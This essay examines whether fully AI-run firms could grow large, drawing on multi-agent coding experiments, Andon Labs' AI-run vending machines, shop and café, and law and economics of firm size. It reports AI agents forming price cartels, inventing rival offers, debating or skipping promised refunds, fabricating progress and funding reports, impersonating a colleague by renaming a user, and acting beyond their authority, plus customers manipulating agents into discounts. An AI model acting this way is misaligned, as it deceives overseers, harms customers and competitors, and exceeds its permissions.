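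It ran an old and a new version of the system on the same models. After four hours, the new version had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on which models it used, and the old version had passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new version eventually passed all the tests.

The two groups differed most with the model Grok 4.5. In its first two hours, the old group saved 68,000 changes to the code, about 70 times the new group's pace. But it also had more than 70,000 conflicts, in which agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor had to stop it. The new group had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. In the old group, 1,173 agents had worked on a single file, and separate planners had unknowingly built three versions of the same component.

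Cursor fixed this with measures familiar to human managers. Each design decision now belongs to one planner, which must write it down. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. If a file gets so large that agents' changes to it keep conflicting, the system blocks new changes until another agent has split it up. Several kinds of reviewer check the work, some of them running on different models, and the agents maintain a short guide for later agents.

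Lin suspects that the system can grow mainly because each agent needs less information in its context, and that working in parallel matters less. A planner never fills its context with code details, and workers don't need to keep the whole plan in theirs. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that teams catch up with a single agent when that agent can no longer make good use of its context.

With GPT-5.5 in every role, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers, and the quality was similar. So the Google that Patel imagines might not need a million copies of Jeff Dean. A few could make the difficult decisions while much cheaper models followed their instructions.

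Lin works for a company that sells such tools. The experiment compares two groups and has no single agent as a baseline. SQLite was also a favourable choice because it has an exhaustive manual and the models had probably seen its code in training. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model that Cursor tried, did worst. It went into runaway spirals that no other model had produced, and Cursor replaced it with GPT-5.5 because there was no time to adapt the instructions. A firm that replaces its whole staff with a newer model may therefore also have to reorganise its management.

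One engineer reportedly supervised about 50 parallel workflows that ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust, and Anthropic has reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once. These examples show that a company can keep many agents busy, but without a comparison with fewer agents, they don't show how much adding more agents helped. Large groups of agents have also coordinated, sometimes very effectively, on goals that nobody gave them.

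### Which work divides well

In the successful cases, an existing program or a thorough manual specifies in advance what each piece has to do. An agent can do its piece while knowing little about the others, and each piece is easy to test. Porting a program is close to ideal because the old version shows how the new one should behave in almost every case.

Much office work is even easier to divide. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers, review a thousand contracts or search a thousand files for security flaws, and hardly need to communicate. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng, who used to lead a research team at Baidu, gives the example of research agents reading many web pages at once. He believes that very many agents will be able to work productively in parallel, though he admits that complex tasks are hard for both people and AIs to break up. He is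 probably right about work that arrives already divided into separate tasks.

Work is hard to divide among agents when each step depends on the last, as in a long chain of reasoning or a negotiation. It is also hard to divide when all the parts have to fit together and nobody has yet decided how, as is often true early in the development of a new product. One agent, or a few, may have to settle the design before the firm can put a thousand copies to work on it. If customers then reject the design, the process starts again.

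Some jobs contain both kinds of work. Mega-Sundar could divide its simulations of Google's future among any number of copies, because no simulation depends on another. But choosing one strategy based on all of them is a single decision, and the managers below can't start carrying out the strategy until mega-Sundar has made that decision.

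## What AI-run businesses have still needed from people

After its managers settle on a strategy, an all-AI firm still has to open bank accounts, rent premises, pay suppliers and get goods to customers. AI agents have tried to do this in several small businesses since 2025, and in every one they needed help from people. Better models would need less help, but even the AIs that Patel assumes would need some.

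### The office shop

Most of the trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has AI agents run businesses and records what goes wrong. It began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which models ran a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, and the models' results varied widely.

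A real shop followed at Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office Slack. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

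People did all the physical work. Claudius could pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock or inspect the fridge. Andon Labs also posed as the wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, so the trial is weak evidence of whether real suppliers would deal with an agent.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with a customer database, a web browser and records of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and that the business opened machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash helped less. It ran on the same model as Claudius, had many of the same weaknesses, and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight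 times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. Staff also stopped several bad decisions. The two agents were about to fix a price for onions to be bought the following January when someone told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius tried to hire a colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. It also announced that a staff member, Mihir, had won an election for chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to Seymour. Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

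By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. They helped with orders, issued refunds by hand and reviewed outgoing emails, blocking one that asked MIT about licensing the university's algorithms to a snack business. When staff were slow to process refunds, an AI chief executive wrote notes about a nuclear payment apocalypse. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It cancelled the orders only after someone asked whether it could afford them.

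### A shop and a café open to the public

In 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of an ordinary shop in San Francisco. The company's founders signed the lease before handing the shop over, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It hired staff but bungled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer.

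In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the trials, Petersson (2026) gave the shop's figures from 4 March to 22 June, when it ran on three successive Claude models. It made 512 sales worth $17,194, and its bank balance fell to $66,612, partly because of rent. Tokens cost $15,744, or about $31 for an average sale of $34, before the shop paid for goods, staff or rent. At that rate the AI manager was expensive for the sales it made, though the ratio may improve, since some of the tokens presumably went on setting up the shop.

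Luna, an AI agent, wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks a human "Board" when a tool breaks, it lacks an ability or the strategy is unclear. This is Luna's own account, and Andon Labs' earlier agents had sometimes invented colleagues and tools.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona posted jobs, hired baristas and negotiated with suppliers. The baristas make the coffee and take payment. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) adds that staff come in outside opening hours to receive deliveries, and that an Andon Labs employee looks after the till and the technology.

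In May, AP's *The barista is human* (2026) put sales at Andon Labs's AI-run café at over $5,700, with less than $5,000 of its budget left. By early June, Petersson says, Mona, the AI running the café, had spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken in about $9,000, a loss of roughly $6,000 before fixed costs. The title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* is more positive than these figures support. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on some of the purchases. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

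Mona was easy to fool as well. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Mona explained how to get a barista to apply it. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and results improved slightly. Petersson cautions that the comparison isn't fair, because Gemini had to handle unusual demand from the launch publicity. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate but perhaps too suspicious. It turned away an influencer who offered promotion in return for something free, a deal Petersson thought might have been worth the cost.

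### What the simulations add

Andon Labs has since made its simulation harder. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs the machine for a simulated year and has to handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end with roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the results Petersson presented, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with around $10,000, followed by the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and then GPT-5.5. An AI-written summary, Performance Golf's *AI Models Exhibit Ruthless Behavior in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5 set a new record in July but gives no figure.

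The best Western score had been rising by about $800 a month. At that pace, reaching $63,000 would take more than five years, though a straight line is a poor way to forecast AI. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below its predecessor, and Petersson links the lower score to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of its training that developed business skills.

Higher scores have also come with worse behaviour. Competing agents formed price cartels, and some invented rival offers to get discounts from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 debated whether to pay a $3.50 refund it had promised. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was part of a simulation, so these results may not show how it would treat a real customer. But they suggest that making a model less eager to please won't necessarily make it a good manager.

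*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 175 ordinary office tasks in a simulated software company, where they could message AI colleagues. The best model at its release finished 24% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 30% in 2025. Today's models are far stronger, so the failures are more informative than the scores. Some agents got stuck on a pop-up window. One couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it renamed another user to match that colleague's name.

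### A start-up that made up its own progress

The journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI to see what happens when AI agents hold nearly all the jobs. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Ratliff and an agent called Kyle were joint chief executives, other agents ran technology, marketing and personnel, and the company had one human intern. The agents ran on Lindy.AI, which gives each one an email address, phone number and Slack account.

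The head of technology reported that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, though nobody had worked on it. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimated that the agents made up a tenth of what they told him. Each agent stored its inventions in memory and later recalled them as facts, so a false report could mislead the company long afterward. A firm that copied an agent along with its memory would copy the false reports too.

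Ratliff had to check everything and keep prompting the agents to work. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged over 150 messages planning it and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down. LinkedIn banned all the agents under its rules against bots, but Kyle had already collected more than 300 connections. The agents did produce a working prototype within three months, an app that browses the web on behalf of people who want to procrastinate. It has some users but no revenue.

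### Which kinds of help would disappear

| Why people stepped in | What they did | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of judgement | Stopped illegal deals, cancelled absurd sales, checked invented reports | Better models, for the most part |
| Missing tools | Issued refunds, ran the till, dealt with broken software | Better software connections |
| Identity and payment checks | Approved purchases, used their own accounts | New rules at banks and websites |
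| Physical work | Stocked fridges, made coffee, received deliveries | Robots, or a purely digital business |
| Legal signature | Signed the shop's lease, employed its staff | New laws, or one human representative |

Errors of judgement matter least to Patel's argument, because he assumes AIs that don't make them. Anthropic suspects that many of these errors came from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. That seems fixable, but it is harder to train a model to be firm with customers and still honest with them.

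Engineers can add missing tools, some of which were withheld deliberately. Anthropic chose not to let Claudius pay for things. An agent that can operate any website needs fewer special connections, but a site's owner can still shut it out. LinkedIn, for example, banned Kyle for breaking a rule that a more capable Kyle would also have broken.

Sweden has a similar barrier in BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals and many services require. Mona applied for one permit because the police service that handles it didn't require BankID, according to Andon Labs. An agent that borrowed an employee's BankID would get further, but the employee would be answerable for whatever the agent did.

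A firm can grow more easily if its need for people doesn't grow with it. Suppose an all-AI firm does the work of 200,000 people, each worker-equivalent makes five purchases a day, and a person takes two minutes to approve each one. The firm would need about 4,200 full-time approvers. If it let agents make small purchases on their own and sent only one in a hundred purchases to a person, it would need 42. Physical work is much harder to reduce this way. A café needs more baristas to sell twice as much coffee, though some firms, such as software companies, may need no people for physical work.

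### Who can own, direct and sign for a company

The need for legal signatures grows least as a firm is copied, because one human board can serve any number of copies. But the law does require people. Delaware, where many of the largest American companies incorporate, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law. The EU leaves most such rules to its members. Germany requires the managing director of a limited company to be a natural person, and Sweden requires the same of board members. France lets a company sit on another company's board if it names a human representative. An ordinary Swedish company, Vectorview AB, is also behind Mona, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

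An AI can't own the company either. Only a legal person can hold shares or other property, and neither American nor EU law treats an AI as one. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny legal personhood to AI.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). A person sets up a limited liability company, a type of business whose owners can write most of its internal rules, commits it in those rules to do whatever a particular AI decides, and then leaves. The company can still hold property and make contracts, but no human remains in it. The model statute that many states follow dissolves such a company after 90 days without an owner, but Bayern argues that the company's own rules can override this. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, has replied that courts should reject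 this reading. The question still seems open, and a firm with billions at stake would be unwise to rely on Bayern's reading.

Everyday contracts are easier. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two pieces of software can make a contract that binds the companies using them, even if no person has looked at the terms. Under the EU's regulation on electronic identification, only a human can create an electronic signature, but a company can use an electronic seal to show that a document comes from it, and software can apply the seal automatically. So an agent with the right permissions can already order supplies in its company's name.

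Rules against money laundering in the United States and the EU generally require banks to find out which people own or control a company before opening an account for it. An AI running a company with no people in it might therefore struggle to pay its suppliers.

Hiring is subject to further rules in the EU. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and in many cases gives that person a right to human review. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires the employer to assign a competent person to oversee it. Both laws would apply to an agent that hires baristas in Stockholm. A firm with no human employees would avoid these particular rules, giving it a small legal advantage over a half-automated one.

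### Who is liable

Suing an AI is useless because it has no money of its own, so the claim goes to the company that used it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. American and European courts would probably reach the same result, since a company is already responsible for its other software.

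The company's human directors can also be liable if they join the board only to satisfy the law and then sign whatever the AI produces, because Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company. Directors of large human companies rely on reports and auditors to meet this duty. Directors of an all-AI firm could do the same if they could tell true reports from false ones like HurumoAI's.

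Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so an all-AI firm with few assets could cause damage that it can't pay for. A human firm could too, but its managers could also lose their careers and their freedom. If the cartels in Vending-Bench had been real, American law would have allowed fines of up to $100 million for each company and up to ten years in prison for the people involved. If no people were involved, only the fine would apply, and an AI might treat it as a cost of doing business.

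The EU has made it easier to claim against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. A supplier whose only loss is an unpaid invoice can't claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

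Lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether AIs should have a legal status of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Many experts objected that this would let manufacturers escape liability, and in 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AIs from serving as company directors or officers.

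Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, by contrast, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, because an AI with something to lose has a reason to cooperate with people. An AI with property could also pay damages, which would fill part of the gap that limited liability leaves. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), fears that companies without people would appeal to criminals, and that American states might tolerate such companies because the states compete for fees from new companies. Hadfield and Koh treat as open questions where the legal boundary of the firm lies and what kind of legal infrastructure would give AI agents an incentive to behave well.

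## How large an all-AI firm could become

An all-AI firm that can sign contracts and pay its suppliers should keep adding copies until the revenue from one more copy equals the cost of the compute that copy uses.

One more copy can add much less revenue than the price of its work. Suppose a firm runs 100,000 copies, and each reviews one contract a day for $100. To sell one more review a day, the firm has to cut its price by a twentieth of a cent. That cut applies to the other 100,000 reviews too and loses the firm $50 a day, so the new copy adds only about $50. If a copy costs $60 a day to run, the firm has grown past its most profitable size, even though its average copy still makes a profit of $40 a day.

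Something similar happens to costs when a firm is big enough to push up the price of compute, because it pays the higher price for every copy it runs. With both effects included, the firm should stop growing when

*p* × *q* × (1 − 1/*e*) = *c* × (1 + *s*/*h*)

Here *p* is the price of a unit of output, and *q* is the number of units that one more copy adds per day. A price cut of 1% raises the firm's sales by *e* percent, which is 2% in the example. The daily compute cost of a copy is *c*, the firm's share of all compute purchases is *s*, and the elasticity of compute supply is *h*, which I took to be 0.5 over one year in the earlier example. A small firm can ignore both brackets because its decisions barely move the price of output or compute.

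The firm will therefore stop growing at a smaller size if the price of its product falls, the price of compute rises, or a new copy adds very little because it needs something that copies can't supply, such as time in a laboratory.

### What $100 billion a year would buy

Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on a single mind, mega-Sundar. If a firm spent that money on ordinary staff instead, it would spend $400 million a day over 250 working days.

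| Cost per worker per day | Basis | Workers | Workers if compute costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low token use | 50 million | 25 million |
| $80 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high token use | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| $300 | Eight hours of agent work at OpenAI, lowest estimate | 1.3 million | 670,000 |
| $600 | Daily use by OpenAI's median researcher | 670,000 | 330,000 |
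| $7,000 | Daily use by OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher | 57,000 | 29,000 |

The world's largest human employer has about 2.1 million people. To match that workforce, the firm would have to get a day's work for $190, or about $24 an hour. GPT-5 cost well below that on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's researchers spend well over that.

The $8 and $80 figures leave out the cost of checking, and OpenAI's researchers use their agents on top of doing their own jobs, so neither end of the table describes a whole company well. A real company would also need a mixture of cheaper and more expensive workers. If 89% of its workers cost $80 a day, 10% cost $600 and 1% cost $7,000, the average would be about $200, and $100 billion would pay for 2 million workers. The most expensive 1% would use over a third of the budget.

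Patel assumes AIs that can do anything a person can, and these might be much more expensive at first. At $3,000 an hour, the price of an AI expert in the scenario described earlier, $100 billion would pay for fewer than 17,000 experts working eight hours a day. If the cost then fell tenfold a year, the same money would pay for about 1.7 million two years later.

A single firm spending $100 billion a year would be spending the equivalent of more than 60% of what the AI industry now earns from tokens, even on a generous estimate. The world's providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, by the count that Epoch AI cites. At roughly $1 per million tokens, the average price that Nishball and colleagues report, they would earn $160 billion a year if customers paid for every token. Actual revenue is lower because many users of chatbots and search summaries pay nothing.

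Whether a purchase of this size would double the price of compute depends on what the firm buys. If it builds its own data centres, $100 billion a year pays for about 8.5 gigawatts. If the world's AI compute draws 30 gigawatts, the firm would add 28% to demand, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the price would rise by about 57% if nobody else cut back. For the price to double, the world total would have to be only about 17 gigawatts, so the last column of the table is somewhat pessimistic.

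A firm that rents a model at list prices adds less to the demand for chips, because much of its money goes to the provider's margin. If $10 of capacity brings in $50 of revenue, as Dylan Patel says, then $100 billion of tokens uses only about 1.7 gigawatts. A firm that owned its model and chips could get up to five times as many workers for its money. But its purchases would raise the price of chips, and if that price doubled, the fivefold advantage would fall to two and a half.

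The firm also has to earn back its $100 billion. A workforce of 57,000 would need to bring in $1.75 million per worker per year, while a workforce of 50 million would need only $2,000 each. But the larger firm would also need to find enough demand for the work of 50 million additional workers.

### When customers have had enough

When AI makes a kind of work cheaper, total spending on it can rise or fall. Suppose the price of a job drops from $100 to $10. If each 1% price cut raises the number of jobs sold by 0.5%, customers buy about three times as many jobs but spend only about a third as much in total. If each 1% cut raises the number by 1.5%, they buy about 32 times as many and spend about three times as much. Tax returns are probably like the first case, since a household needs only one a year at any price. Custom software may be like the second, because many small businesses would like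 their own program but can't afford one today.

Imas and colleagues include this difference in their model of firm size, which produced the earlier formula for the best size. Their unit of money is the cost of running one copy. In what they call a deep market, buyers pay 0.3 per unit of output, however much a firm produces. In a niche market, buyers pay 0.3 for the first unit, less for each further one, and nothing after 200 units.

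The seven-copy firms described earlier, whose AI has average human abilities, produce about 35 units each, so the niche has room for several. If the AI were better than every human at both coding and writing, but no better at coordination, seven copies would produce about 247 units, more than buyers in the niche would take even for free. The firm would therefore have only 5.2 copies, enough to make the 181 units that buyers want. If the AI also became so good at coordination that a larger firm always got more out of each copy, 3.7 copies would be enough. In the deep market, the same AI would form one giant firm.

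In the model, people do most of the work in the niche. Two human firms of six specialists supply 165 units, and the AI firm supplies the rest by operating about a tenth of the time. The specialists accept far less than it costs to run a copy because their only alternative pays a quarter of that cost. If people had a better alternative, or compute were cheaper, the AI firm would supply more, but it would still need only a handful of copies.

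No real market is deep in the strict sense, because nobody buys an unlimited amount at a constant price. How deep a market seems depends on the seller's size. The world's demand for software is practically unlimited for a firm with a hundred AI programmers, but a firm with 50 million might have to cut its price sharply to keep them busy.

A firm can also need fewer copies as its sales grow. If each copy's output doubles in a year and sales grow by half, the firm needs a quarter fewer copies. For this reason, Imas and colleagues expect firms in their model to shrink again some time after AI becomes good enough at coordination to produce giant firms. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of a firm's power, since a firm with 100,000 copies might outsell a rival that runs ten million copies of a worse model.

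A firm that has filled one market can enter another. Hadfield and Koh give two reasons to expect this. An AI that learns one business may learn the next more easily, and keeping unrelated skills in one firm may cost less. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which an economy of specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms operating in many industries. An all-AI firm with five copies in each of 10,000 niches would have a workforce of 50,000, and copies in different niches would hardly need to coordinate. AI research could also create new products, which would give the firm customers it didn't have to take from other firms.

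An engineer replaced by AI loses wages and buys less, as a reader of Patel's essay objected. But if the firm makes more profit, its owners can spend it, and if it cuts its prices, everyone else can buy more. The mix of things people buy would change a lot, so a firm that sells cheap goods to office workers might do badly while one that builds data centres does well.

In an extreme case, the customers could be machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply too fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the ones that work properly. The fast multipliers take over until the economy consists entirely of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. This argument about what could happen to a price system isn't a forecast, but it shows that a shortage of human customers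 wouldn't necessarily stop AI firms from growing.

### Inputs that copies can't supply

Extra copies of an AI worker can lose their value even when customers still want the product. Suppose a drug company's laboratory can run 100 experiments a day, and 1,000 AI chemists decide which ones. With 10,000 chemists, the company may choose somewhat better experiments, but it still runs only 100 a day. It could spend its money on a second laboratory instead, but money can't shorten a five-year clinical trial to one year or buy more of a regulator's time than the regulator has available.

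Economists call such inputs weak links, or bottlenecks. Their importance depends on how well a firm can use more of one input to make up for too little of another. A standard formula for this is

output = (*a* × *X*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *X* is the scarce input, *Z* is the work that copies do, and *a* is the weight of the scarce input. The number ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A low σ means that the inputs replace each other badly. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *Z*^ρ shrinks towards zero as the firm adds copies. Output then approaches a ceiling of *a*^(1/ρ) × *X*. The table shows that ceiling for a firm that starts with one unit of each input and of output.

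| Elasticity of substitution σ | Highest possible output if *a* is 10% | If *a* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times the start | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

How large an all-AI firm could become depends mostly on σ, which nobody seems to have measured for anything like such a firm. Imas and colleagues use 0.5 for coding and writing, but only as an illustration. The true value probably differs between industries, because a software company can often work around a missing skill, but a drug company can't make up for missing safety data with better writing.

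The economist Charles Jones has written about weak links for years, mostly in work on economic growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several of his papers. In 2017 he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones found that AI could in principle produce ideas without people and make growth explode, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. In 2025 Charles Jones applied the argument to research, where the slowest steps limit how many ideas AI can produce. In his 2026 model with Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate both production and research, but growth still speeds up less than one might expect because σ is below 1 and human labour improves slowly.

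*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be verification, the work of checking what AIs have done. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people have to check would prevent growth from exploding. That may be right for growth without limit, but checking is much less of an obstacle for a single company. With σ at 0.5 and a weight of 1%, the ceiling in the table is 100 times the starting output, which would turn a medium-sized company into one of the largest in the world.

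Davidson and colleagues reach a more optimistic result in a 2026 paper, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts with Jones's work. In their model, innovations in one field help other fields, and growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A firm's weak link therefore isn't necessarily permanent. If AI chemists invent a cheaper way to run experiments, or a simulation that replaces some of them, *X* also rises, which raises the ceiling.

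Physical work may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines, while some that people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes two cases. If compute is limited, people can keep physical jobs just because automating them would use too much of it. If compute grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, no matter how much compute is used. If Patel's assumption includes robots that can do what hands can do, it rules out the second case but not the first.

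A firm held back by a shortage of something other than AI workers will spend less on copies and more on what it lacks. For the drug company, that may mean spending most of the $100 billion on laboratories and trials. The firm could still become enormous, but the owners of laboratories would get much of the money.

### Who earns the profit

Patel's essay is mostly about what a firm could do with unlimited copies of the best workers, and less about what would happen if every competitor had the same workers.

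Suppose a firm charges $100 for a month of bookkeeping that uses $10 of compute. If other companies can rent the same model, they can undercut the firm until the price barely covers the compute and a normal return. Customers then save nearly $90 a month, and the firm earns almost nothing. Chatterji and colleagues think that making money from ideas will be a central problem for companies once genius is a commodity. They add that even a founder with an army of AI employees would face competitors that can build the same army.

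Somebody other than the customer may get the $90 if an input is scarce.

| What competitors can't easily get | Who can keep much of the $90 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Customers |
| A model that does the job | The company that owns the model |
| Enough compute | Owners of chips and sites with power |
| Records needed to do the job well | The firm that holds the records |

If only one company has a model that can do the bookkeeping, it can raise the price of its tokens until its customers have hardly any profit left. Chatterji and colleagues describe how a few powerful AI suppliers could squeeze firms' profits this way, and how the firms' own customers could also squeeze them if they are well informed. If several companies have good models but chips are scarce, the profit goes to whoever owns the chips. A firm with exclusive data has a better chance of keeping its profit, which is why Patel expects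 intellectual property to become more valuable.

Google is an unusually favourable example for Patel because it designs its own chips, trains its own models and holds a great deal of data about its customers, so it could collect the profit at almost any point in the supply chain. A start-up that rents a model and sells bookkeeping has none of these advantages, no matter how many copies it runs.

A firm that reorganises around AI more cheaply than its competitors can also earn extra profit until they catch up. Human companies often take years to catch up because they have to change their procedures and retrain their people. All-AI firms could presumably copy a good idea much faster, so the early firm's advantage would be worth less.

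Competition makes each firm smaller but the industry larger. In the contract-review example, a copy costs $60 a day. A single seller facing a demand elasticity of 2 would maximize profit by charging $120 for a day's work, since each extra review adds only half its price to revenue. Competing firms would push the price down to about $60. At half the price, customers would buy four times as many reviews, so the industry would run four times as many copies, spread over many owners.

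AI firms may not always compete on price, though. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which pricing algorithms independently learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is also evidence of this from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough with lower prices, and forcing them to experiment seems to help. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that a supplier could sell every firm in an industry an agent that is good at keeping prices high, without any agreement between the firms. This would be especially easy if all the bookkeeping firms rented the same model. On the other hand, customers may have agents that continually search the whole market for the lowest price.

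Workers' pay also depends on what an AI copy costs. Imas and colleagues draw on the economist Pascual Restrepo for the idea that people can keep jobs even if AI is better at everything, so long as their pay reflects how productive they are compared with AI and what compute costs. In their model, a firm that uses both will offer a person

pay = cost of a copy × (output the person adds / output a copy adds)

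If a copy costs $80 a day and a person adds half as much output as a copy, the firm will pay her up to $40. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, it will pay her at most $4, and she will probably do something else. In the paper's example, specialists keep their jobs throughout, but their pay falls from 4.15 times the cost of a copy before AI arrives to 2.90 times when AI matches the average human, and 0.39 times when it beats everyone at both tasks.

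People who do weak-link work could see their pay rise. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if total output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. If only people can do the task and their number is limited, they can charge more and more for it. The cost of compute limits everyone else's pay. Because the stock of compute grows quickly while the number of people changes slowly, the owners of compute would probably receive a growing share of all income.

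### Whether one firm would take over

Patel asks why a firm that can copy any worker would pay another company's markup. It could run its own copies of lawyers, chip designers and accountants instead. If every firm reasoned this way, the first to automate everything might absorb the rest of the economy.

Avoiding suppliers' markups gives an all-AI firm only a limited reason to do more work internally. If many companies rent out the same AI lawyers, competition keeps the markup small, so a firm saves little by running its own. Suppliers can charge a large markup when they have something scarce, such as exclusive data, but a firm can't get that data by copying workers. Doing everything internally saves the most when suppliers charge a lot for work that any good copy could do, but those high markups should quickly attract competitors.

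A better argument for one firm is that larger firms might produce more per copy. In the model by Imas and colleagues, a very large firm with coordination *y* above 1 needs copies roughly in proportion to output raised to the power 1/*y*. If *y* is 1.1, splitting the same output equally between two firms takes 6.5% more copies, and splitting it among ten takes 23% more. If *y* is 1.01, splitting it among ten takes 2.3% more. *y* would therefore have to be well above 1 before competition between several very large firms required many more copies. If *y* is below 1, each firm's share shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

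A single firm would also lose an outside check on its plans that several firms have. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel takes from Gwern the point that planning inside a company needs such a check. Profit and loss provide it. They are slow, but they don't depend on the planner's opinions. A company that is wrong about what customers want will eventually lose money, even if its internal reports are favorable.

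The more a firm does for itself, the harder it is to judge how well each part is doing. A company that buys legal advice can see what other lawyers charge and switch if its own are bad. A company with its own legal department can still compare it with outside law firms. If there are no outside firms left, it has only its own estimate of what the department is worth. A firm that did everything would still learn whether it made a profit overall, but it would have trouble telling which of its thousands of departments contributed to it.

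Patel imagines that the board of such a firm could spend $10 billion on compute to search through possible one-year plans, or let departments compete and give more money and copies to those that do well. This competition would do some of what a market does, but the firm itself would still have to set accurate prices for whatever the departments supply to one another.

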